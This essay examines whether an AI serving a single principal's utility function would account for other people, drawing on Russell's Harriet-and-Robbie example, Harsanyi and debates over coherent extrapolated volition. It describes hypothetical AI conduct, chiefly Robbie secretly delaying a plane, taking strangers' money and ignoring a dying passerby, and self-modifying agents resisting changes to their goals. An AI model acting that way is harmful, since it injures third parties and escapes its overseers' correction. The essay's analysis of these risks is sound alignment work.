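# Would an agent that maximises one person's utility give weight to what other people want?

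## What it means to maximise one person's utility

A person's utility function assigns each outcome a number, and a higher number means that the person prefers that outcome, all things considered. Economists use utility functions to describe people's choices, and AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should bring about. One proposal combines these uses by giving a machine the utility function of a single person, its principal, and no other goal. People disagree about how such a machine would treat everyone else its choices affect. Some expect it to neglect them or do worse. Those who disagree reply that most people care about other people, so the principal's utility function already includes that concern and the machine would act on it.

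In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the problem with a story about Harriet and her robot, Robbie, which attends only to her preferences. Harriet has her twentieth-anniversary dinner at seven and a meeting with the secretary-general at seven thirty. Robbie tells her not to worry, because it has delayed the secretary-general's plane by causing some kind of computer malfunction. The secretary-general apologises and offers to meet for lunch the next day.

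Russell calls this "loyal" AI and thinks the outcome depends on what Harriet cares about. If she is scrupulous and altruistic, Robbie never interferes with the plane. If she cares nothing for others, Robbie delays planes and perhaps siphons money from strangers' bank accounts. When a passerby has a heart attack, Robbie carries on home so that her ice cream won't melt. A sadistic Harriet would be worse still, because Robbie would look for ways to hurt people. Russell concludes that loyal AI is hard to make work unless the design also accounts for the preferences of people other than the owner. His conclusion concerns the whole range of possible owners, but the outcome for any particular owner depends on her utility function, so it matters what a utility function can include.

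### Expected utility

Maximising would be simple if every action had one certain result. Mostly actions don't, so the agent has to average. For each action *a* it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by that outcome's probability, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total.

The numbers in the sum measure how much the person wants each outcome, which can differ sharply from the amount of money at stake. A 1 percent chance of slightly over a billion dollars is worth, on average, a dollar more than a guaranteed ten million, but hardly anyone would choose it. When Russell asked his graduate students what chance of a billion would persuade them to give up the ten million, they said about 50 percent. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained such preferences by supposing that the utility of money grows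 more slowly than the amount.

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 justifies describing a person this way. They proved that if someone's preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms, that person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage violates this axiom. They have no utility function over pizzas, and whichever of the three an agent chose for them, they would prefer another.

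The axioms do not restrict what a person's preferences are about, so maximising utility implies neither selfishness nor kindness. In *Reasons for Altruism*, the philosopher David Schmidtz points out that this model of rationality does not even assume that people care about welfare, their own or anyone else's. He recalls David Hume's remark that one could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. A person can just as rationally want a life of self-denial in the service of others.

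(Whether real people satisfy the axioms is another matter. Russell grants that nobody behaves rationally in full, and supposes only that an adult has roughly consistent preferences over future lives. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, are more doubtful: they argue that some human values resist measurement on a common scale, in which case parts of the ranking would be missing.)

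### Utility and wellbeing

Wellbeing is narrower than utility. It is how well a person's life goes for them, and people want many things that don't affect it or that make it worse. Suppose Harriet is the scrupulous version of herself, and Robbie can either delay the plane or telephone the secretary-general's office and ask for another time. The made-up scores below are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Harriet's wellbeing | Harriet's utility |
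|---|---|---|
| The office agrees, and she makes both appointments | 10 | 10 |
| The office refuses, and she misses the dinner | 4 | 4 |
| Robbie delays the plane, and she makes both appointments and never learns how | 10 | 2 |

Of the three outcomes, the delay ties for best by Harriet's wellbeing but is worst by her utility function, because she minds what happens to the people on the plane. If the office agrees with probability 0.6, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 in either column. An agent that maximised her wellbeing would delay the plane, which is worth 10 in that column, while an agent that maximised her utility would ask, because the delay is worth only 2 in the other. If Harriet were indifferent to what happens to the passengers, the two columns would be the same and both agents would delay the plane.

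An outcome can score badly for Harriet even if she never finds out about it. The economist John Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want real achievements, love and respect, and would not settle for a perfect illusion of them. They also want other people's happiness to be real. Parents who make sacrifices for a child may enjoy doing so, but Harsanyi takes the child's happiness to be their main aim and their own a secondary one. The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a person who wants above all that his children should not starve after his death. A utility function can rank outcomes that the person never learns about, and an agent that maximises it gains nothing by hiding bad ones from its principal.

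Russell's own test for a preference fits this a little awkwardly. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life the viewer might lead, and to say which is better. If the film shows only what Harriet lives through, the delayed plane and the rescheduled meeting can look exactly alike, and the passengers are left out of the comparison. Russell clearly intends something wider, since he describes preferences as covering everything a person might care about, and altruism as placing substantial weight on the wellbeing of others, but somebody still has to decide what the film shows. His sadistic Harriet raises a similar difficulty. Robbie must report back to her so that she can enjoy the harm, but if she wanted the suffering itself, and not just the enjoyment, she would not need a report.

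Some philosophers would reject the table's division into two columns. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) discusses the view that people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied, along with rival views that wellbeing consists in mental states such as pleasure, or in goods such as health and friendship. If every preference counts, sparing the passengers is good *for Harriet*, and her wellbeing score for the delay falls to match her utility. Hare leans this way, since he holds that frustrating a desire harms a person's interests even if the person never knows. If Robbie is instructed to maximise Harriet's utility, the right-hand column, its choice does not depend on which view is right. An instruction to promote "Harriet's wellbeing" is much less safe, because on the mental-state view it would require Robbie to delay the plane.

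### Which of her preferences?

"Harriet's utility function" is still ambiguous, because what people choose can conflict with what they say they want. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, and call them revealed preferences. Harsanyi describes a heavy smoker, Jack, who decides after much thought that smoking is not worth the risk and seeks medical help to stop, but keeps smoking. Harsanyi trusts Jack's stated preference for quitting over his smoking, because seeking help shows that Jack means it. But he does not trust stated preferences in general, because some people profess preferences that they think are fashionable and end up convincing themselves. A professed concern for strangers could easily be one of these.

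A third candidate is what the person would want on reflection. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, separates "manifest" preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on mistakes, from "true" ones, which the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. In a later paper, he describes Ron, a pneumonia patient who asks for medicine B when only A would cure him. Ron has a manifest preference for B but an informed preference for A, so an agent that served him well would bring A. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "extrapolated volition" for a similar idea, what people would want if they knew more, had weighed more arguments and understood themselves better. However, nobody can observe an informed preference, which Harsanyi himself calls a theoretical construct.

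He also drew a line of a different sort, between what he called in 1955 a person's "subjective" preferences and their "ethical" ones. The 1977 essay renames them personal and moral. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour. Most people's are not wholly selfish, but they favour the person's own interests, and those of family and friends, well above the interests of strangers. Moral preferences are the ones a person has in those "possibly very rare" moments of deliberate impartiality. To find them, Harsanyi asks which society the person would choose given an equal chance of landing in each of its *n* social positions. A rational chooser would then maximise the average of everybody's utility:

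W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / *n*

The two sets of preferences can conflict within one person. Harsanyi saw no contradiction in someone morally disapproving of an unequal distribution of income that enriches them, yet still preferring it and even fighting to keep it.

Suppose Harriet walks past every collecting tin, sincerely says that people like her should give away a tenth of their income, and has never looked into what the money would do. An agent that went by her choices would give the poor little or nothing, while one that went by what she says would give them a tenth of her income. An agent that used the preferences she would have if she knew the facts might give more or less than that, depending on what she made of them. An agent that maximised W would treat Harriet as one person among eight billion, and she might reasonably object that it was no longer her agent. Harsanyi's terms support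 her objection, because he reserves "utility function" for personal preferences and calls W a social welfare function.

Because of that choice of words, an agent that maximises the sadistic Harriet's U inherits any malice in it. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, even where they would survive full information and careful thought. But this exclusion applies to W and removes nothing from Harriet's own U.

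### Caring about others, and needing them

Suppose Harriet always treats the secretary-general with great consideration. Her motive could be direct concern: she cares how the secretary-general fares for its own sake, so the secretary-general's fortunes are a term in her utility function. Or her concern could be instrumental, because she needs the secretary-general's goodwill for something else she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* draws the same distinction, noting that the word usually means acting for another person's sake but sometimes covers any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive. Motives are hard to infer from behaviour. In an example from May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, Pam pulls Jim out of a burning building, and a defender of psychological egoism can always insist that Pam did it for herself.

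The difference between instrumental and direct concern often hardly matters among humans, since people who need each other's goodwill have to behave decently to get it. But it matters a great deal with a capable agent, because instrumental concern lasts only as long as decent treatment is the easiest way to the goal, and Robbie has just found an easier one. Making Harriet legally liable for any harm Robbie does would give him a reason to avoid harm for her sake, but Russell thinks that a Robbie with an unscrupulous owner would simply delay planes undetectably. If Harriet cares directly about other people, Robbie has a reason to avoid even undetected harm to them, because the harm itself lowers her utility.

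Someone who values other people only for his own benefit can come to care about them for their own sake. Harsanyi imagines a lonely man who sets out to make friends purely for his own benefit, realises that he will benefit most from real friendship, and so cultivates a genuine concern for them. An agent that copied his utility function before this change would treat the friends as useful acquaintances, while one that copied it afterwards would look after them.

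Harriet may care directly about how well another person's life goes or about what that person wants. Suppose her husband wants to climb Everest. If her utility function includes his wellbeing, Robbie might secretly block his permit, whereas if it includes his desires, Robbie would book the guides and check the oxygen. Russell defines altruism by the wellbeing of others, but then describes the indifferent Harriet as caring nothing for their preferences. Giving weight to desires is more respectful, but it means counting whatever the other person wants, including a wish to see the neighbours fail.

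### Three questions about one function

Whether Harriet's utility function includes concern for others depends on what she cares about and which version of her preferences the agent receives. Even if the function includes that concern, it may be too weak to change the agent's choice. Suppose that she scored the plane delay at 5 instead of 2. She would still mind about the passengers, since she would score the delay at 10 if she didn't. But asking the office is worth 4 + 6*p*, where *p* is the chance that it agrees, and this is less than 5 when *p* is below one in six. The agent would then delay the plane, even though it had fully counted her concern for the passengers.

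Even if Harriet's utility includes concern for other people, Robbie may not detect it. Robbie has to infer the 2 or the 5 from evidence. If its only evidence is a record of Harriet's past evenings, and nobody offered to ground an aircraft for her on any of them, it could just as well infer a 10.

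## The argument that concern for others is already in the function

Harriet may well care about strangers. Some people think this answers the question, because Robbie will then give strangers whatever consideration she wants them to have. The clearest versions of this argument come from a dispute over a rival plan to build a very powerful AI that would serve everyone at once. Critics asked why builders who wanted to be fair to humanity shouldn't instead build an AI that served only the builders, and let it act on their wish to be fair.

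### One person's volition and everyone's

The rival plan starts from extrapolated volition, which, like Harsanyi's informed preferences, can differ from what a person asks for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is for box B.

Extrapolation can go well beyond correcting beliefs. In one example, Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, though he has convinced himself that he is doing it because Steve hurts people. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This result depends on Fred's own wish to be better. If he were content to hate Steve, extrapolation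 would give much less reason to exclude the murder. How many people have such a wish is an empirical question.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this procedure to every living person and has the AI act where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style article on the proposal, gives an example. On reflection, nearly everyone would want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

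Yudkowsky's scheme considers how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. It also takes less agreement to stop something than to make it happen. He wanted the AI to model people's influence on one another, since someone who made every decision in isolation would turn out differently. He meant CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's volition could replace with something else.

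### The argument in steps

In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, the forum contributor cousin_it (2010) asked how anyone could sincerely want an AI to serve anything except their own volition. If Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out humanity's best wishes, cousin_it asked, why couldn't it examine Yudkowsky and infer his best idea for fulfilling them? Katja Grace, an AI researcher, made the same point in a 2015 summary of CEV, writing that your own volition will give weight to what other people want if that is what you want.

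Applied to Harriet, the argument goes like this:

1. Harriet's utility function ranks outcomes by everything she cares about. That can include how other people fare, what they want, and whether anybody asked them.
2. If she wants other people's wishes to count, her function already gives them weight, and exactly as much weight as she wants.
3. Robbie can take any course of action within its power, including acting on the CEV of all humanity.
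4. If Harriet's function ranks that course highest, Robbie will take it. Otherwise Robbie will take one that she ranks higher.
5. By her own lights, therefore, Harriet loses nothing if Robbie serves her alone.

Call this the containment argument, since it treats other people's interests as something that her function contains. Its proof is one line long. Let *g* be the action of serving all of humanity through CEV, and let EU be expected utility by Harriet's function. Since *g* is one of the actions *a* that Robbie can choose from,

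max EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*g*)

This is a tautology, because the best available option is at least as good as any particular option. *g* could equally stand for serving Harriet's family, her country or all mammals. The proof doesn't depend on her character, so the inequality also holds for the sadistic Harriet, and her neighbours have reason to doubt that it protects them.

Suppose a drought leaves Harriet and her neighbours with a single reservoir. She scores three plans: 5 for keeping all the water for her gardens, 7 for equal shares, and 9 for giving the neighbours enough to drink and wash while she keeps the rest. Robbie carries out the plan she scores at 9. Her concern for the neighbours has changed the outcome, because without it she would have kept everything. But the neighbours also have crops to water, and they would have voted for equal shares. The containment argument shows that they get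 what Harriet wants them to have, but not that they get a share they would accept.

It also doesn't give anyone else a reason to choose Harriet as the principal. One commenter on *Two questions about CEV that worry me* expected almost everyone to find CEV an acceptable compromise and an improvement on the present, but far worse than having their own desires fulfilled at the expense of the rest of humankind. If that is right, billions of people would each be best suited by an agent of their own, but those agents can't all be in charge of the same world.

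Robbie serves only Harriet's preferences, but that doesn't mean it must act selfishly. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler pointed out that all of a person's desires belong to that person, including the ones that have nothing to do with their own good, so ownership cannot be what makes a desire selfish. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later made the same point against psychological egoism, arguing that every motive comes from the person who acts and that a motive is selfish because of what it aims at. When Pam pulled Jim out of the burning building, the desire to do so was hers, but that is no evidence that she did it for herself.

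Butler's point is less reassuring for strangers than it sounds, because he counted hatred as well as love among the desires for which people sacrifice their own interests. Harriet could therefore be unselfish and still wish somebody harm.

### What else the function contains

Some of those who answered cousin_it thought that one person's volition was too risky to copy. It might contain a wish to help humanity, but one commenter pointed out that it also contains "lots of poorly-understood other stuff", much of it more or less random and some of it bound to be bad. The reply was that the same worry would also justify giving the AI a few concrete wishes, such as a volcano lair, instead of CEV. The commenter disagreed, because a short list of wishes would leave out much that is good, including whatever the AI needed to interpret the list sensibly.

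By Harriet's own lights the other stuff is not a problem, as long as she would still endorse it on reflection. Her neighbours have more reason to worry about it, and they might prefer a large group to a single person. Yudkowsky expects hatreds to cancel out in a large group. Some Israelis hate Palestinians and some Palestinians hate Israelis, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. If Harriet has a grudge against the family next door, Robbie's instructions contain nothing to cancel it. (Cancelling does depend on numbers. If nearly everyone dislikes a small minority, the minority's dislike of them will not offset it.)

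The same commenter raised a worse case, in which the builder has a stroke shortly before the AI reads their volition. Extrapolation can correct some kinds of error. If Harriet wrongly thinks that the passengers on the delayed plane will enjoy the extra time at the airport, Robbie can use its better knowledge. But if a stroke has damaged her capacity for sympathy, more facts and more time to think may not restore it, and an accurate extrapolation would then preserve the damage.

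Illness is the most vivid way to go wrong, but there are others. An example on Arbital has the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence and telling it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked himself what he would advise terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. He would tell them not to trust their present selves, to extrapolate, and to include the whole world. He thought they would give him the same advice, so he took it.

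Including everyone in the world reduces the effect of misreading any one person. If an AI averages the volitions of *n* people and misreads one of them by an amount *e*, the average moves by *e*/*n*. This is negligible for eight billion people, but equals *e* if the AI considers only one. Including more people would not reduce the error from a flaw in the extrapolation method that distorted everyone's volition in the same direction.

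A misreading, unlike the worry about odd desires, counts against the arrangement even from Harriet's point of view. The inequality concerns the function that Robbie has, which may not be the one she would stand by if Robbie read it after the stroke or read it badly. She might find the mistake easier to spot than humanity would, though. Another commenter on *Two questions about CEV that worry me* wondered how anyone could tell a correct CEV from a bug, since the answer may be something no individual now wants. If the AI announced that people would, after enough thought together, choose to walk around with watermelons on their feet, it is hard to see who could contradict it. Harriet's extrapolated volition could surprise her too, but she is one living person, and Robbie can explain it to her.

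### Being a jerk about it

Arbital presents CEV as what you would do with a superintelligence if you were trying not to be a jerk. By that standard, builders are jerks if they have the AI do only what they themselves would want. Someone who gives everybody a volcano lair because volcano lairs are neat isn't selfish, but is still a jerk to everyone who doesn't want one. Harriet's neighbours in the drought have a similar complaint, because she was kind to them on terms that she chose.

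Yudkowsky's first answer to cousin_it was "Don't be evil". The reply was that a builder who does not want to be evil already has that preference, so the AI would act on it without being told to. This is the containment argument again, and it works for a scrupulous Harriet. If she dislikes making decisions for other people, Robbie will consult them, and if she dislikes it enough, he will leave the decisions to them. But what worries other people is having to live with a Harriet who never minded deciding for them, and the argument does not help them in that case.

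An agent that serves only one person is hard to recommend to everyone else. Yudkowsky imagines Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky's response is to tell would-be advisers that he will delete their own names from their advice before reading it. Without Dennis's name, his principle becomes "give the world to somebody", which is useless as an instruction and has few supporters. "Build Robbie to serve Harriet" has the same problem when Harriet proposes it. Harsanyi's impartial chooser has to set their own identity aside in much the same way.

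Arbital makes a related point about persuasion. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to let an AI settle it from the evidence, as long as neither gets to dictate the answer. Alice and Bob could likewise agree on a procedure for extrapolating people before they know what it will recommend. But Alice will have trouble persuading Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition alone. Carol would have to expect Alice's volition to match her own better than Bob's does, and if that is her reason, she may as well ask for her own to count.

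However, CEV does not entirely avoid this difficulty, because people can also disagree about whom to extrapolate. A commenter on the article imagines one person who wants equal weight for everyone now living, a rich person who wants people weighted by their present influence, an old-fashioned person who wants to include everybody who has ever lived, and a parent of many children who wants to include future generations. Each of them could give this advice without naming themselves.

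### Fighting over the machine

If a machine is going to serve one person, anyone with a chance of being that person has a reason to seize it, and everyone else has a reason to stop them. Yudkowsky wanted CEV partly to remove this motive for conflict. Several commenters on *Two questions about CEV that worry me* argued from self-interest that people are more likely to give you money and less likely to kill you if you build an AI for all of humanity.

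The containment argument does not answer this objection. Its inequality compares only what Robbie might do once it is running, but people can react earlier, when they learn what Robbie is for. Suppose Harriet assigns a utility of 10 to a world in which Robbie serves only her, 6 to one in which it serves everyone, and 0 to a failed project. Suppose also that other people would oppose the private project much more fiercely, so it has a 30 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent for the public one. The private project then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the public one 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Harriet should therefore build the public one, judging by her own utility function alone.

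Harriet's concern for her neighbours is only instrumental here. If she were certain that nobody could stop her, the private project would be worth 10 and the public one 6, and she would go back to the private one. Commenters in the same discussion suggested several ways a builder could need less cooperation, such as raising money for one project and secretly building another, or finding a single rich backer and compromising with one person instead of billions. Ten people helping Yudkowsky could also agree with him to take an eleventh of the universe each. One commenter doubted that good intentions would help much, because governments would treat anybody openly building such a machine as a supervillain, whatever its goals.

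The reasoning may not even favour equal shares. The commenter who listed rival ways of weighting people on Arbital also argued that, if the aim is to prevent conflict, it is natural to give each person just enough influence that they have no incentive to break away. Equal weights would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people best placed to cause trouble. A bargain made only to avoid conflict would probably give a subsistence farmer very little influence.

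### Starting from one mind

Yudkowsky also considered an AI that gave every individual their own wish. He rejected this as a starting point, calling it a "one-way hatch", because a collective volition could decide to split into individual ones, but individual volitions could not turn themselves into a collective one. They would have no way to jointly rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever.

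The objection does not carry over neatly to a single principal such as Harriet. If her volition were to serve everyone, Robbie would start serving everyone, but only Harriet can bring about that change. Even she may lose that ability because, as Yudkowsky points out, a self-modifying agent with a constant utility function won't let anyone tamper with that function. If Robbie has the preferences that Harriet held at forty, and she becomes more generous at sixty, Robbie will go on serving her earlier preferences, unless at forty she already wanted it to follow such changes.

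Yudkowsky's example of an infant fits the single principal better. Suppose an AI extrapolates a six-month-old baby using only what is in the baby's mind. Adults take for granted that the baby will become a human adult, an idea that Yudkowsky thinks comes from genes and parents and is nowhere in the baby's psychology. An AI that followed the baby's volition literally might turn it into a strange super-infant and leave its parents bereft. The AI would consider nothing outside the baby unless the baby's extrapolated volition called for it. Yudkowsky has similar worries about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's. He isn't certain that the super-infant would be a mistake, and he imagines a distant civilisation asking what right anyone has to judge its choice, but he doesn't want the programmers to settle the question in advance.

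The parents in this story love the baby, but their love makes no difference to the AI. Harriet's neighbours are in a much better position than the parents, because she has had decades to start caring about people. But Robbie cares about other people only as far as it finds that Harriet does, so if it finds that she doesn't, the neighbours' own feelings and wishes won't make it care about them.

### Animals, and everyone except the builders

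Defenders of CEV use the containment argument themselves when someone asks why they would extrapolate only humans. Arbital gives three replies to people who would like to include other mammals:

- **Error.** The builders could be wrong to include mammals, and could not easily undo it. If mammals do deserve a say, human volitions will give them one after enough thought.
- **Dreadful wishes.** Even if animals' welfare matters, their extrapolated volitions might be very strange. They might outvote the humans and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.
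- **Politics.** Not everyone cares about animals. To avoid a fight over who rules the world, people who do care can spend their own share of influence on protecting them.

The article admits that the replies about error and dreadful wishes would equally support leaving out everybody except the AI's contributors. The contributors could be wrong to include the rest of humanity, and if including it is right, their own volitions will lead to its inclusion. They can care about other people's welfare and still fear that those people's volitions contain something horrible. It is hard to see how a defender of CEV could accept this reasoning for chimpanzees and reject it for Harriet's neighbours.

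The remaining reason for leaving out other mammals is political. They aren't sponsoring the project or deciding whether to allow it, and they won't be angry with people who try to take over the world. The article treats the dead in much the same way, noting that the physicist Leo Szilard cannot object to being left out. This is a real difference between chimpanzees and neighbours, but it is a difference in power, and CEV is also supposed to include young children and uncontacted tribes, who have no more power over the project than chimpanzees do. Arbital's answer is that ignoring powerless living people seems like something a jerk would do, that they will be present in the future, that their relatives might take offence, and that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. But animals will also be present in the future, and plenty of people would take offence on their behalf, so the case for excluding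 them rests mostly on the simplicity of the boundary.

A contributor to the utilitarian critique *CEV* draws the opposite lesson. The contributor argues that any choice of which minds count already puts your own values into the process, and so would be happy for an AI to extrapolate the contributor's values but lacks that confidence in humanity's. Some people, the contributor notes, want to spread life throughout the universe regardless of suffering. The containment argument appeals to this contributor because they care *more* about others than they expect most people to, so egoists are not the only people who would want a machine of their own.

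In practice, animals might do well under CEV. According to Arbital, hardly anyone would probably gain much from hurting them in a world with superintelligence, so even a small minority strongly opposed to it should be able to prevent it. Robbie, however, maximises only Harriet's utility. If she is indifferent to animals, millions of vegetarians can affect what Robbie does only to the extent that she cares about the vegetarians.

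### If most people are selfish

Whether a larger group is safer for outsiders, as it has seemed so far, depends on who is in it. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 percent of people are nice, or would be after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might vote to let anyone do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The voters would lose nothing under this rule. He thought this outcome unlikely but called his reasons for thinking so worthless. In 2004 he held that programmers could switch off a CEV that was heading toward such an outcome but must not steer it.

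The later Arbital article takes up the problem under the name "selfish bastards". It supposes that 90 percent of humanity would, on reflection, allow people to own artificial minds as slaves, and it proposes a staged check:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and lets them approve or reject the first result without editing it.
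2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would not bother with other people's wishes or welfare. The contributors vote again.
3. If they reject that as well, the AI shuts down safely and its builders rethink.

According to the article, the second stage is poetic justice, because people who think it is fine to act unilaterally can hardly object when the builders unilaterally leave out that part of them.

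Under this check, humanity's volition takes effect only if a small group of contributors approves it, and everyone else has to trust that the group is decent. This requires less trust than relying on Harriet does, because the contributors can only say yes or no. The filter in the second stage is also a good test of whether Harriet would give weight to other people's wishes or welfare if nobody could stop her. Her neighbours can rely on the containment argument only if she would.

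If the 20 percent figure were right, a principal picked at random would be nice one time in five. A search for somebody wise and kind might improve those odds, but Yudkowsky opposed giving the job to humanity's best people, partly because even they may not be good enough. He also thought that programmers who wrote their own criteria for wisdom and kindness into the search would be taking over the world by proxy.

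### Including people who want others to suffer

Selfish people are content to leave others alone when they gain nothing by hurting them, but some people may want others to suffer for its own sake. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a procedure that includes everyone can give these people enormous power. His objection, which Arbital added in 2023, concerns a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates bargain over what to do, and a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if they fail to agree.

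Suppose that 1 percent of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Score heaven at 1, an empty future at 0 and hell at −100, and assume generously that each of the other 99 percent would create heaven for everybody. For an ordinary person, a breakdown in the talks is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1 percent can demand all the resources in the universe in exchange for not hurting anyone, and the other 99 percent do better by agreeing. Yudkowsky fully accepted the point and added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV.

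*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* argues that the scenario itself does not cause the problem, and that a large class of other designs avoids it by giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. If someone wanted to torment Harriet's neighbour, the neighbour would have influence over whether the AI adopted that preference, and the would-be tormentor could no longer get it adopted by threatening everybody.

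Cederborg's objection also applies to a single principal chosen at random, because that person would be a random dictator. Handing Robbie to them would be worth the same −0.01 to everyone else. If people know that Harriet is one of the 99 percent, however, her agent is worth 1 to them on these numbers, and they would be foolish to swap it for a negotiation in which a few sadists could extort concessions. They would need to be very sure of her, because anyone who wanted the job in order to create hell would have every reason to seem as kind as Harriet. Once Robbie was running, her neighbours would have no influence over her preferences about them.

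## How concern for others can be written into a utility function

Harriet's scores for the plane and the reservoir were single numbers, with no account of how she arrived at them. Splitting a score into parts, one for how she fares and one for how each other person fares, shows what would have to be true of Harriet for her neighbours to do well. The simplest way to do this is in *Human Compatible*. Russell separates a person's "intrinsic well-being", which covers things like shelter, warmth and safety, from their preferences about the wellbeing of others. (He grants that people dispute whether the two come apart so neatly.) His example is a world with only two people, Alice and Bob, whose wellbeing is w_A and w_B. Alice's utility is

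U_A = w_A + *a* w_B

and the number *a* is her caring factor for Bob.

If *a*, the weight Alice's utility function gives to Bob's wellbeing, is 0.5, she will give up one unit of her own wellbeing to raise his by more than two. If *a* is 1, she values his wellbeing as much as her own. If *a* is 0, she is completely selfish. She wishes Bob no harm, but she will take everything he has and leave him starving if she can get away with it. If *a* is negative, her utility rises when Bob is worse off, even if her own wellbeing stays the same. At −0.5, she would give up one unit of her own wellbeing to reduce his by more than two.

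Russell's Robbie serves both of them, by maximising the sum of their utilities. If Bob's caring factor for Alice is *b*, the sum is

U_A + U_B = (1 + *b*) w_A + (1 + *a*) w_B

When Alice is selfish and Bob's factor is 0.5, this Robbie gives her wellbeing a weight of 1.5 and Bob's a weight of 1, so Bob will typically end up with less because he is nicer. Russell thinks Bob would be at peace with this, and asks anyone who finds that unrealistic to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. But Bob still has his weight of 1, which protects him from the worst that Alice might do. An agent that served only Alice would use her utility function alone, which gives Bob's wellbeing a weight of zero however kind he is to her.

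A factor of 0.5 means nothing without a scale for wellbeing, and economists have long doubted that different people's scales can be compared. Russell quotes William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anybody being able to tell. This is a serious problem for an AI that adds up everyone's utility, but a smaller one for an agent with a single principal, because the factor can record how much of her own comfort Alice would give up for a particular improvement in Bob's life. She may misjudge what the improvement is worth to Bob, but the agent needs only the amount she would give up for it.

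### Where the formula comes from

Jeremy Bentham's list of pleasures included those that people take in the pleasures of anyone they wish well, and in the pains of anyone they wish ill. Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, complains that economists pushed such motives out of sight as they made the theory of consumer demand more rigorous. His own model restores them. A person's utility depends on what they consume and on some characteristic of other people, R, such as a spouse's standard of living or a rival's prestige:

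R = D + *h*

D is the level the characteristic would have if the person did nothing, and *h* is the change they pay for. Someone who cares about the other person spends money to raise R, while someone who envies them spends it to lower R. Becker mentions "talking meanly about or even physically harming" the neighbours as ways to lower it.

In one of Becker's results, a husband cares about his wife and gives her part of his income. Say he earns 80, she earns 20, and he gives her 30 so that each can spend 50. If 10 of his income moved to her, he would cut his gift to 20 and each would still spend 50. As long as he keeps giving, the split of their earnings does not affect what either consumes. An agent with his utility function would do the same, and would treat any windfall she received as a reason to give her less.

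*Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) still uses the basic form. Each player's utility includes an altruism factor multiplied by the payoffs of their neighbours in a social network. It also includes a bonus for doing what the neighbours do, so a player can cooperate out of conformity without caring about others.

### Caring about what Bob wants

Alice's formula gives weight to how well Bob's life goes and none to what he wants. She can care about his desires if his whole utility takes the place of his wellbeing. If Bob cares about her in the same way, then

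U_A = w_A + *a* U_B

U_B = w_B + *b* U_A

Each utility now depends on the other. Substituting the expression for U_B into Alice's line gives U_A = w_A + *a* w_B + *ab* U_A, and collecting the U_A terms gives

U_A = (w_A + *a* w_B) / (1 − *ab*)

With both factors at 0.5, this comes to about 1.33 w_A + 0.67 w_B. Both weights are larger than before, since Alice is pleased that Bob is pleased that she is doing well. But her own wellbeing still counts for exactly twice as much as his, and dividing a whole utility function by the same positive number never changes which outcome comes top. Alice's agent would therefore do just what it did under the simpler formula. Bob's factor *b* has no effect on its choices, so as long as *ab* is below 1 he could adore Alice or loathe her and it would treat him the same. (This assumes that wellbeing, his and hers, is all that Bob cares about.)

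Mutual love doesn't necessarily lead to equal shares. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023), which derives the same solution, adapts a puzzle from *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*. Romeo and Juliet each have one helping of spaghetti. Her utility has a weight of 2 in his, and his has a weight of a quarter in hers. If Romeo gives Juliet about 70 percent of his helping, his utility rises from 6 to about 6.3 and hers from 2.5 to about 2.9.

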